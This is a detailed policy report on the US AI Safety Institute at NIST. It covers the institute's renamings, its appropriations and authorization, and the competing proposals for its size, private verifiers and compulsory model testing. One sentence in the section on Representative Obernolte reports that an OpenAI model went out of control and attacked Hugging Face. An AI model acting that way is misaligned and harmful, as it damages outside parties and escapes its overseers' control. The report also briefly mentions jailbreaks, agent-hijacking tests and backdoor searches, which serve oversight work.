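# The US AI Safety Institute at NIST: its funding, its staff and its part in setting standards

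## What the institute is and how it gets money and authority

The United States has a small federal office that tests advanced AI models and helps write technical standards for them. It started as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) after an executive order of October 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the end of September 2026. In this report, "the institute" refers to the office under all three names.

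The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as a research unit that reports directly to the NIST Director and has offices in Washington and San Francisco. It mostly runs structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. One team tests models for hacking skill and another for skill in chemistry and biology. A third attacks AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to see how easily an outsider could take them over. Another team tests the general abilities of frontier models (the most capable at the time), one measures how much AI helps people in real jobs, and one manages agreements with companies and drafts guidelines.

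The institute cannot force developers to hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine. Leading companies let it test their models before release under voluntary agreements.

### Why a measurement agency got the job

NIST is a measurement agency. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) lists the duties Congress has given it, which are to develop and maintain national measurement standards, to give others the means of measuring consistently with them, and to make sure they are compatible with those of other countries. Day to day, NIST provides calibration, test methods and quality assurance for industry, but it does not regulate the industries it serves.

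Executive Order 14110, which led to the institute, connects AI safety to NIST's work on measurement. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Its first principle is that AI must be safe and secure, which it ties to "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". Such evaluations are hard because two teams that test the same model for the same dangerous skill can get different answers if one writes better prompts, gives the model better tools or allows it more attempts. Someone then has to work out which result to trust, and NIST has long dealt with this kind of question for other technologies.

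NIST's lack of regulatory power probably helped as well. A company that gives federal testers access to an unreleased model exposes the model's weak points, and it will do so more readily if the testers cannot penalize it for what they find. But because NIST cannot require testing, the company can also refuse it or stop partway.

### Three names for one office

According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, the institute's original mission was to lead US efforts on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models. To get models to test, it signed its first research agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Under these voluntary contracts, a company gives the institute access to models or information for joint testing and research. The institute and its British counterpart then tested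 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, and the US institute published draft guidelines for public comment. Its main work since has been agreements, tests and guidelines.

The institute's legal basis soon changed. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). In another order later that month, he told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, including the institute, and to help write an action plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025). In May, Axios reported on a draft press release that renamed the institute but kept "safety" in the title and left its responsibilities largely unchanged (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025).

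The final version dropped the word. In early June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* makes the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research, and gives it six tasks:

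- Write guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards.
- Sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
- Assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people adopt foreign ones, and how the international competition stands.
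- Look for security holes and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden means of access or control.
- Work out test methods, and run tests, with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
- Represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

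Readers at the time disagreed about how much this changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the old core mission continuing under a new name. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* describes a shift from broad AI safety to national security and competitiveness. Both readings hold up. The office stayed where it was, as NIST (2025) confirmed that month, and it kept signing the same sort of agreement, later with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but its choice of subjects changed. "Safety and trust" could cover almost any harm from AI, while the 2025 text directs testers toward a few weapons-related risks and foreign models, though "such as" leaves room for others. The office's duty to argue against other countries' regulations is diplomatic work, which is unusual for a laboratory.

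In July 2025, America's AI Action Plan gave the institute seventeen tasks, which NIST groups under measurement science, coordination between agencies, voluntary standards, security research, national security evaluations and analysis of global competition. Since then the institute has assessed several Chinese models, including ones from DeepSeek and Z.ai. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported that it was looking for outside partners in March 2026. The plan is an instruction from the President to his own officials. It adds no legal powers or money, so the administration had to ask Congress separately for funds to carry it out.

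The third name came from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), agencies across the executive branch must now, as far as the law permits, write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. For the purposes of the order, SI covers everything federal law already defines as AI, including ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations. Readers who take "super intelligence" in its usual sense of a machine far beyond human ability will therefore misjudge what CAISSI works on.

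NIST quickly adopted the new name, which appeared on its careers page for the institute by 30 September. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), its long-standing topic page on AI, was revised the same day. The name changed more than the order required, since simply swapping the terms would have produced a Center for SI Standards and Innovation. The mission barely changed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as in June 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that "NIST staff" has replaced NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the partner for work on standards.

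Wiley warns that the new vocabulary may cause federal documents to drift away from international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programs, all of which use the term "AI". That would be at least a nuisance for an office that is supposed to help write international standards. The order also directs the President's science adviser to draft a legal definition of SI for Congress. Wiley expects the proposals to extend to the laws behind NIST's AI standards work, so the wording could matter more later than it does now.

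### Guidelines, standards and regulations

Two kinds of document appear in the institute's mission, guidelines and voluntary standards, and it is easy to confuse either of them with law.

A guideline is recommended practice that NIST publishes under its own name. In late 2026 NIST was taking comments on a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. The draft covers how to measure uplift, the extra ability that people gain at a task from using AI. Once NIST finishes the document, following it will be voluntary unless a law, a contract or an agency rule adopts it.

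A voluntary consensus standard comes from a private standards body, where companies, governments and other experts agree on a text through open procedures. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and its sister body for electrical technology published in 2023. It describes how an organization should manage the AI systems it builds or uses. Firms can pay an auditor to certify that they meet it, and some do because customers ask. NIST staff can help draft such standards and contribute test methods, but NIST does not own the result.

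A regulation is binding. Cars are the comparison in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026): researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration run cars with dummies inside into walls, share the data with the public and prescribe national safety standards. A manufacturer may not sell a new car that fails to meet them. (The official name for these rules is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, so the word "standard" alone is no sign that a document is optional.)

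The institute writes guidelines and contributes to consensus standards, but has no part in issuing regulations. The White House has not moved to set up a regulator for frontier models either. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, expands voluntary national security oversight of these models but does not require licensing or pre-release clearance.

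The institute's voluntary work can still gain some force through federal purchasing. The institute has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. A firm with no obligation to the institute may care a good deal about its tests if a federal contract depends on them.

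### How the money arrives

The federal budget year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal year (FY) 2027 began on 1 October 2026. The administration published its budget request for that year in April 2026, and NIST published a long justification of its own share. The request is the President's proposal to Congress and has no legal effect.

The House and Senate appropriations committees then each write a bill for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies, which funds NIST along with the FBI, the Census Bureau and NASA. The two chambers agree on a common text and pass it. When the President signs it, it becomes an appropriation, a law that provides money, usually for one fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) has a table with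 columns for the previous year's law, the request, the two bills and the final act. At the end of April, only the first two columns had numbers in them. The FY2026 act totaled $82.6 billion. The institute gets roughly $10 million a year, or about one dollar in every 8,000.

Congress often passes annual funding late. Trump signed the FY2026 act on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. During such a gap, agencies usually operate under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds their funding at the previous year's rate. If Congress cannot agree on one, much of the government shuts down, as it did in October and November 2025. A continuing resolution normally includes no money for new work, which is a problem for an office whose subject changes from month to month.

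Congress funds NIST through three accounts. The institute draws on the one for Scientific and Technical Research and Services, which also pays for NIST's laboratories. Even in a signed appropriations act, the size of that account is a poor guide to how much is available for AI. In FY2026, almost a third of it, $405 million out of $1,249 million, was for one-time projects that Congress had picked.

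The amount Congress wants a particular program to get appears in the text that the committees publish alongside the act, which is a committee report or, for the final law, an explanatory statement. The House Science Committee takes its FY2026 figures for NIST's accounts and programs from such a statement. The administration can propose organizing the accounts and programs differently. For FY2027, it wants to split the research account into seven new programs, with AI in one for "critical and emerging technology". Congress does not have to agree. A year earlier, the National Science Foundation asked to merge two of its accounts, but the final act kept them separate.

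This committee text has less legal force than the act. In the leading case, *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had paid for a regional program for disabled children out of a lump-sum appropriation and then ended it, although committee reports had mentioned the program over the years. The Supreme Court let the decision stand. When a statute gives an agency a lump sum, the agency may choose how to spend it within the purposes the statute allows, and language in a committee report does not by itself remove that choice. A sentence in an explanatory statement that sets aside money for the institute therefore gives it only limited legal protection, though agencies mostly obey the committees because the same people write next year's bill.

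### What an authorization would change

An authorization is a law that creates a body or program and sets how much money Congress may later give it, but does not itself provide any. NIST has authorizations, including some for its work on AI standards, but the institute has none of its own. Successive administrations have run it under the general powers of NIST and the Commerce Department, so a new Commerce Secretary can rearrange what a previous one set up.

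Lutnick gave the institute a new name and a new mission simply by announcing them. The 2026 name change did not need an act of Congress either. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, which was also for the executive branch to decide. Officials could also shrink the institute by spending less of NIST's research account on it, within any limits the appropriation sets. The one modest check is that recent appropriations acts for Commerce have required agencies to notify the appropriations committees before they reorganize or rename an office. This gives the committees time to object but does not let them veto the change.

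If Congress passed a law creating the institute by name inside NIST, with a list of duties, a Secretary could no longer abolish it, move it to another agency or remove any of its duties. Changing its legal name would also take a new law. Executive Order 14434 did not change the wording of statutes, so it could have changed little more than the name on the institute's website. People harmed by a breach of the law could also sue. For example, the Minority Business Development Agency, another part of the Commerce Department, has had its own statute since 2021. Trump ordered it cut to the legal minimum in March 2025, but a group of states sued, and in May a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the cuts.

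For FY2027 the administration has asked for only enough money to close that same agency down. It has asked for no money for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advises small manufacturers and that Congress wrote into law in 1988. Congress gave the partnership $175 million in both FY2025 and FY2026, according to the House Science Committee. A program's place in law therefore doesn't stop a President from proposing to end it or oblige Congress to fund it.

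An authorization would also do little to limit informal influence over the institute. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the White House had become an informal second boss for the institute's officials. A law that kept the institute in NIST would not obviously forbid that unless it also set rules on who directs the staff or who decides what they publish. Companies could also still decline to hand over their models unless Congress made testing compulsory, which would make the institute much more like a regulator.

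However, duties written into a statute are slow to change, and in 2025 the institute took on foreign models and seventeen new tasks without waiting for Congress. A law that listed the risks worth testing for in 2023 would probably have needed amending by now. It would be safer to write the institute's home agency and its duty to test into law, and let NIST decide which risks to test for.

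## The main views on how large the institute should be and what it should do

People who have taken a position on the institute disagree about its size and about its legal status and powers, which Congress could decide separately. One camp wants it to stay inside NIST but grow several times larger, with its own statute and steady funding. Another wants it to stay small and voluntary while companies and private standards bodies do most of the work. The third thinks that money will achieve little unless developers have to let someone test their models before release. The camps overlap. For example, OpenAI wants both a bigger institute and compulsory tests, and at least one free-market think tank that opposes licensing now supports a larger budget.

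### A larger institute inside NIST

Supporters have often asked Congress for more money through coalition letters. In April 2024 more than 80 organizations asked the appropriations committees for the full $48 million that NIST wanted for its AI work (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). The federation organized the letter with Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, and three other groups. The signers included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, which don't usually side with those companies. A month earlier, the director of the Center for AI Policy had welcomed the request as a start but said it was much too small for the risk (*Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request*, 2024).

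That July, more than 45 organizations asked the Senate Commerce Committee to make the institute permanent. They backed the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill by the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young. The committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* lists two more senators from each party as cosponsors. The committee approved the bill, but it never became law.

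Later letters had fewer signatories. The letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published in May had 24, including Anthropic, and the one from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had 26, none of them a developer of frontier models. The argument for funding also changed with the administration. The 2025 signatories still wrote about preventing misuse of AI that could threaten public safety, while the 2026 signatories presented the funding mainly as a way to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan and keep America's lead.

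These letters show wide support for something fairly vague. They concern NIST's AI work as a whole, and the institute received only $10 million of the $55 million Congress set aside for that work in FY2026. The 2026 signatories asked for an increase without naming a figure. Signing also placed no new duties on the companies.

*Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a memo by Robusto for Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the economic argument for a larger institute. A good method for measuring what a model can do helps every developer, including the rivals of whoever paid for it, so no single firm has much reason to develop one and give it away. If NIST does this work, companies can concentrate on their products, and new firms can enter the market without building everything from scratch. Robusto compares this to the internet, where private companies built on basic protocols that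 came from the Defense Department's research agency. The comparison fits shared methods better than tests of particular models, which the large developers run anyway.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, instead bases its view on how little the government knows. Developers keep much of what they know about frontier models secret because of competition, and officials get few briefings. There is no commercial market for answers to some questions that matter to the government, such as whether foreign models contain backdoors, or how capable a freely downloadable model can become before it poses an unacceptable biological risk. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 turned out to be much better at hacking than earlier models. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later,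 the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattack still had no access to Mythos.

To work out what would prevent such surprises, the think tank estimated the staff and computing needed for each task the administration had already given the institute. With about $26 million a year, the institute could run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but it would have little capacity left to inform the intelligence agencies or work with industry and international partners. All the tasks together would cost about $84 million, compared with the roughly $15 million the institute had in FY2026, a third of which came from a loan. This is a useful way to argue for growth because it takes the mission as given, so anyone who thinks the sum is too large has to say which tasks to drop.

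The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a still more ambitious office, a "CAISI+" inside the Commerce Department with its own high-security computing facilities. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, published after Trump's return to office, urges his administration to work with Congress to continue the institute's technical work and focus it on specific and realistic risks to national security and public safety.

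The leading supporter in Congress is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors a bill to write the institute into law. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. It provides $20 million a year, but Obernolte told a hearing in July that the institute really needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had said she would support that amount. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, agreed that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources". The same week, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Obernolte cited the attack as a reason to hurry.

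Supporters of a larger institute want a statute partly because it would make the money easier to use. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) suggests that a more stable office might attract more talent. That seems right, because a researcher with a good job at an AI company has little reason to leave it for an office that the next Commerce Secretary could break up.

### Why companies want a stronger tester

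OpenAI asked for much more than the coalition letters did. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, the company called on Congress to make the institute permanent, fund it properly and give it faster hiring and access to classified computers. It also wanted the institute's director to report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet member, which would loosen the tie to NIST. Anthropic has also advocated well-funded teams inside NIST and wants sustained investment in testers.

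Developers have several reasons to ask for a stronger examiner. One is that the government has knowledge they lack. A company can ask its own model how to make a nerve agent or a nuclear weapon, but the people best able to judge how dangerous the answer is may work with classified information. OpenAI's blueprint lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing as things no private company can replicate.

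State laws are another reason. California, New York and Illinois have each developed legislation on frontier models. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the common core of these laws and then preempt them, so that federal law would override state rules on the same risks. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that testing the most advanced systems takes expertise and access that no state can fully match. A capable federal tester therefore strengthens the case for a single national rulebook. Anthropic also wants a federal regime, but would let it override state law only if it is at least as strict as the strongest measures Anthropic itself proposes.

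Companies also stand to gain credibility. A bank deciding whether to install an AI agent has more reason to believe a federal laboratory than the agent's seller. GovTech reported that technology lobbyists were pressing the government for a testing protocol that would give firms a government-backed certificate while letting them operate as they chose.

Finally, a regular test is more predictable than what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended the models for everyone to ensure compliance. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, attributes the order to a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that another company had found and reported to officials who had not been involved in earlier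 safety tests. The government eventually lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the models safe. The episode gave every developer a reason to prefer a known procedure, though it cannot have been OpenAI's original motive, since its blueprint came out ten days earlier.

The companies' support does not necessarily extend to giving the institute power to block a model. Under OpenAI's plan, the institute could only recommend changes, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The companies may also support the institute because certification would give them an advantage over smaller competitors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers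 would struggle.

### A small institute with voluntary tests

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made that suspicion the center of his case against the institute in 2024, when he was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the committee's summary, *Sen. Cruz*, he used his opening statement at the July meeting on the Cantwell-Young bill to accuse "Big Tech and the Radical Left" of working together to empower regulators at the expense of entrepreneurs. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that he had filed dozens of amendments, one of which would have replaced the bill's entire text. According to MeriTalk, Cruz said the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute" and objected that NIST's guidance on AI risk covered misinformation, environmental harm and bias.

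The institute's narrower mission of June 2025 removed much of what Cruz disliked. In the Department of Commerce release announcing it, Secretary Lutnick promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". His remark makes sense only if voluntary documents can bind people in practice, which is the main worry of those who want the institute kept small.

Once large companies follow a guideline, a legislator or agency can make it compulsory with a short clause, because the technical text already exists. John Thune, a Republican like Cruz and now the Senate majority leader, had proposed a bill of this general kind, under which NIST would monitor for dangerous AI activity and the Commerce Department would enforce the rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the institute's lack of an authorization and asked the White House in March 2025 to work with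 Congress to keep NIST's approach voluntary and flexible. It prefers to deal with harms as they appear, using laws on product recalls, deceptive practices and civil rights that already apply to AI.

Events in 2026 gave this worry some support. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models and kept it secret. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) warned that the framework could become as prescriptive as a licensing system and that outsiders would suspect favoritism whichever way a decision went. The left-leaning Center for American Progress took a similar view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. However, the pressure came from the White House rather than from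 a NIST guideline, so keeping the institute small would not have prevented it.

Free-market writers also think that standards tend to favor the firms that help write them. A large developer can send staff to every drafting meeting and propose tests that its own models already pass. The cost of complying is then trivial for that developer but a burden for a startup. R Street quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Robusto instead expects NIST's shared tools to help newcomers. They can both be right, because a compulsory certificate may shut out the same small firms that free tests help.

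The cost argument against growth is weaker, because the institute's current budget is so small that freezing it would save almost nothing. There has still been real resistance to spending. According to Robusto, the House's appropriations bill for FY2025 would have given NIST $83.5 million less than it requested. A Cato Institute analysis also lists wasteful spending among the recurrent problems of government-funded research. The more serious objection to growth is that an office with ten times the money will probably acquire more duties, some of which may be regulatory.

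The last argument is that private testers could do the job better. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have proposed independent verification organizations, which would be government-licensed private auditors that developers would hire. Sexton, who is neutral between private and government testing, says the case for them is that they would combine oversight with private-sector incentives and might be harder for a White House to pressure. The Cato analysis also predicts that private auditors would make it harder for officials to block a disfavored company's models with unfounded safety claims. Even the Institute for Progress accepts that industry already excels at testing general abilities, and it would assign few of the AI Safety Institute's staff to that work.

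A private auditor who depends on a developer for income may not want to upset it. Cato also worries that the industry could capture the licensing system meant to police it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, notes that there are only about five frontier developers and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry to serve them.

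By 2026 several free-market groups were defending the institute as preferable to licensing or other coercive powers. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argued in May that developers already gave the institute their models voluntarily and that the government did not need coercive authority, which it could abuse to extract political concessions. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner the same month recommended the institute as an "early alert system" that would make licensing unnecessary. The Cato analysis, from June, went further and supported building out the institute in its current role. It estimated that $100 million a year would cover the expected costs with a generous margin, and it raised the concern that the draft law would let the institute's authority lapse after three years. The free-market argument is therefore now more about the institute's powers than its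 size, at least among the groups that have looked at it closely.

### Tests that developers cannot refuse

Transformer argues that money alone is not enough, because nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the institute. The institute appears to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the June order, but its findings had little influence on the decision, which the President's advisers and several business leaders fought over. A bigger budget would have improved the findings, but the same people would still have ignored them.

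Proposals for mandatory oversight go back further than that. In 2025 the Center for AI Policy called for mandatory national security audits, in response to the same White House request for comments to which R Street replied that NIST's role should stay voluntary. More proposals followed in 2026. In May the conservative group Humans First asked for mandatory testing and government approval before deployment (Washington Examiner, *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*). In June *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, supported compulsory checks by independent verifiers, with the institute and other government bodies deciding how much risk is acceptable. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, argues that voluntary commitments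 should give way to enforceable law, which R Street wants to prevent.

Sexton makes the longest case for compulsory testing, arguing that a developer can walk away from a voluntary system at any time and that the country would not accept this for medicine or nuclear energy. Sexton also mentions cars, but that comparison is weaker than it looks, since American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards and need no approval before a sale. Under Sexton's plan, testing would be compulsory for frontier models, continue after release, and follow published procedures as far as security allows. A model that fails would stay off the market, though a decision to block it should be temporary and reversible where possible. Sexton also wants the institute to have at least $100 million a year, whether it or a private body does the testing.

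The heads of the three leading American developers have all accepted some version of outside testing. Axios compared their proposals in July 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, which is funded by industry and regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Sam Altman of OpenAI uses the International Atomic Energy Agency as his model and proposes a US-led forum that would certify countries as well as companies.

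The detailed plans are more cautious than these comparisons suggest. Anthropic (2026) would require large developers to engage an independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law. The evaluator would get the company's unredacted risk reports and its most capable models, and would publish an opinion on whether the company had judged the risks correctly. Anthropic also gives lawmakers options for letting a government agency fine a developer, forbid further releases until the developer corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court first, or let it act only on listed violations, not on its own estimate of the risk.

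OpenAI would make testing compulsory only once the AI Safety Institute has the expertise and capacity to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the requirement is effective only as far as the safety institute can keep up, because a developer may release its model once the deadline passes. A future Congress could therefore make the requirement ineffective without repealing it, by underfunding the safety institute. OpenAI could reply that the deadline protects developers from an office that delays their models for a year.

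Obernolte and Trahan proposed a different approach in the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. Private verifiers would examine the safety practices of very large developers, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. The foundation, a center-right think tank, signed the 2025 letter for more NIST funding, so it evidently sees no conflict between a strong NIST and private verifiers. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether it should be released at all.

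| Proposal | Who tests | Is a test compulsory before release? | Who can stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The institute, with certified private assessors for periodic reviews | Yes, once the institute is ready and if it meets the deadline | Nobody under this plan |
| Anthropic | Independent evaluators, and perhaps later a government agency | Reviews are compulsory and regular, but not tied to each release | Several options, including an agency or a court |
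| Hassabis, as described by Axios | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Not at first | The body, if its reviews later become conditions for market access |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | Audits are compulsory, but no verdict before release | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Sexton | The institute or private verifiers | Yes | The body that Congress puts in charge of vetting |

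Any compulsory scheme also has to define what it covers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends reviewing developers instead of individual models. A system's abilities depend on the underlying model, the software around it and the computing power it can use, so a developer could make an approved model considerably more capable without training a new one. Reviewing the developer would cover such changes, but it would give the reviewer much more work.

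### Would compulsion cost NIST its trust?

Some people who value NIST highly want it kept out of such decisions. McBride (2024), a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity* that the agency had earned its reputation by keeping to measurement science and staying out of politics. Judging particular AI systems, McBride argued, would give companies and political factions a reason to influence the results and make other countries more likely to doubt them. McBride saw an early sign of this in a press report that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the choice of a former OpenAI researcher to head AI safety at the AI Safety Institute.

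McBride criticized direct testing of any kind, and the record since then is fairly reassuring on that point. The institute has tested many models, and more companies have signed agreements with it. But his argument is stronger if a bad result can keep a product off the market. A developer would then have good reason to involve lawyers as well as engineers, dispute the test methods and share only what the law requires. Congress can require a company to hand over a model, but it would find it much harder to make the company's engineers explain where the model is likely to fail. Testers who have only a few weeks need that kind of help.

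One answer is for the institute to report what it finds and leave the decision to the developer, as OpenAI proposes, or to a court or another part of the government. This would help, though companies would still have a lot at stake in the report. Sexton's answer is that politics is already involved, because the White House can block a model through export controls whenever it likes. The Institute for Law and AI also argues that, even if the June order was justified, the government improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. On this view, the trust that McBride wants to protect is already at risk, and a fair statutory procedure might restore some of it.

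Britain's AI Security Institute also lacks direct regulatory powers, but Transformer reports that it has more influence across its government than the American institute has in Washington. The safety documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by the Americans. The British institute also has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. This suggests that a voluntary tester can achieve a lot with enough money and good access to ministers, which complicates the argument for compulsion. But the same arrangement may not work in Washington, where the officials who matter have shown little interest in the institute's findings.

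### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how quickly a government office can test models. Compulsory tests before release would require testers who can finish in time, and developers release new frontier models every few months. People who want a larger institute believe that more staff and computing power would let it keep pace. Those who prefer private testers doubt that a government office of any size can move that fast.

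The cost depends a good deal on how long a test stays useful. The Institute for Progress assumes that the institute can build most of its tests in a first wave, run them for many years without major changes and move the engineers to other work. If new models outgrow the tests much sooner, the institute would have to keep rebuilding them, and $84 million could be too little.

A bigger budget would also achieve little unless the institute can hire experts. Kratsios told the House hearing that the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and that he hopes to attract them for temporary tours of duty. Without them, the institute could not carry out a legal duty to test every frontier model. Private verifiers could pay more, but they would be recruiting from the same small group.

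The dispute over standards is about who helps write them and how those people benefit. Company experts know the most about frontier models and have the most to gain from standards that suit their companies. Their involvement could improve the standards or merely favor large firms, depending on how much of their advice NIST and the standards bodies adopt and whether smaller firms can afford to comply.

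Views on the institute's independence depend partly on whose influence people fear. Cruz worried about regulators in league with big companies, while Sexton is more concerned about a White House that rewards its friends. Concern about political influence crosses party lines. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, cited reports that the institute had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. Yet ABC News reported that some people would like the institute to be closer to the President because they think it might gain prominence and perhaps money.

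R Street and Sexton disagree about who should carry the burden of proof. R Street objects to treating innovators as "guilty until proven innocent" of harms that have not happened. Sexton wants developers to pass a test before release, as drug companies do. Choosing between them means weighing the harm of delaying a useful, harmless model for months against the harm of releasing a dangerous one. Evidence won't settle that choice, because people who agree on every fact about the institute could still weigh the two harms differently.

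## Whether the institute can keep up with new AI models

When its tests are ready, the institute can assess a new model's general abilities, hacking skill and safeguards in about three weeks. It did so in the summer of 2026 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it published a narrower assessment of another Chinese model a week after that model's release. It is much harder to judge whether the institute keeps up with American models, because it has published very little of its work on them.

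### How an evaluation works

The evaluation of GLM-5.2 is the best documented. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the institute downloaded the model. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, so anyone can copy and run its trained parameters. The institute hosted it on its own cloud servers. It needed high-end graphics chips and engineers who could set them up properly, but it didn't need to negotiate with Z.ai.

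To test an unreleased American model, the institute needs an agreement with the developer. According to NIST (2026), these agreements give the institute access before and after release and let it share results with the company in confidence. They also waive the terms of service so that testers can attack the model's safeguards. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to CAISI's announcement of its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This matters because a model that refuses to write an exploit (code that turns a software flaw into an attack) may still be able to write one. But the company decides when to hand over the model, which determines how long testers have before release. Confidentiality can also hinder testing, and CAISI has announced that it is working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on software for running tests while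 protecting developers' and data owners' secrets.

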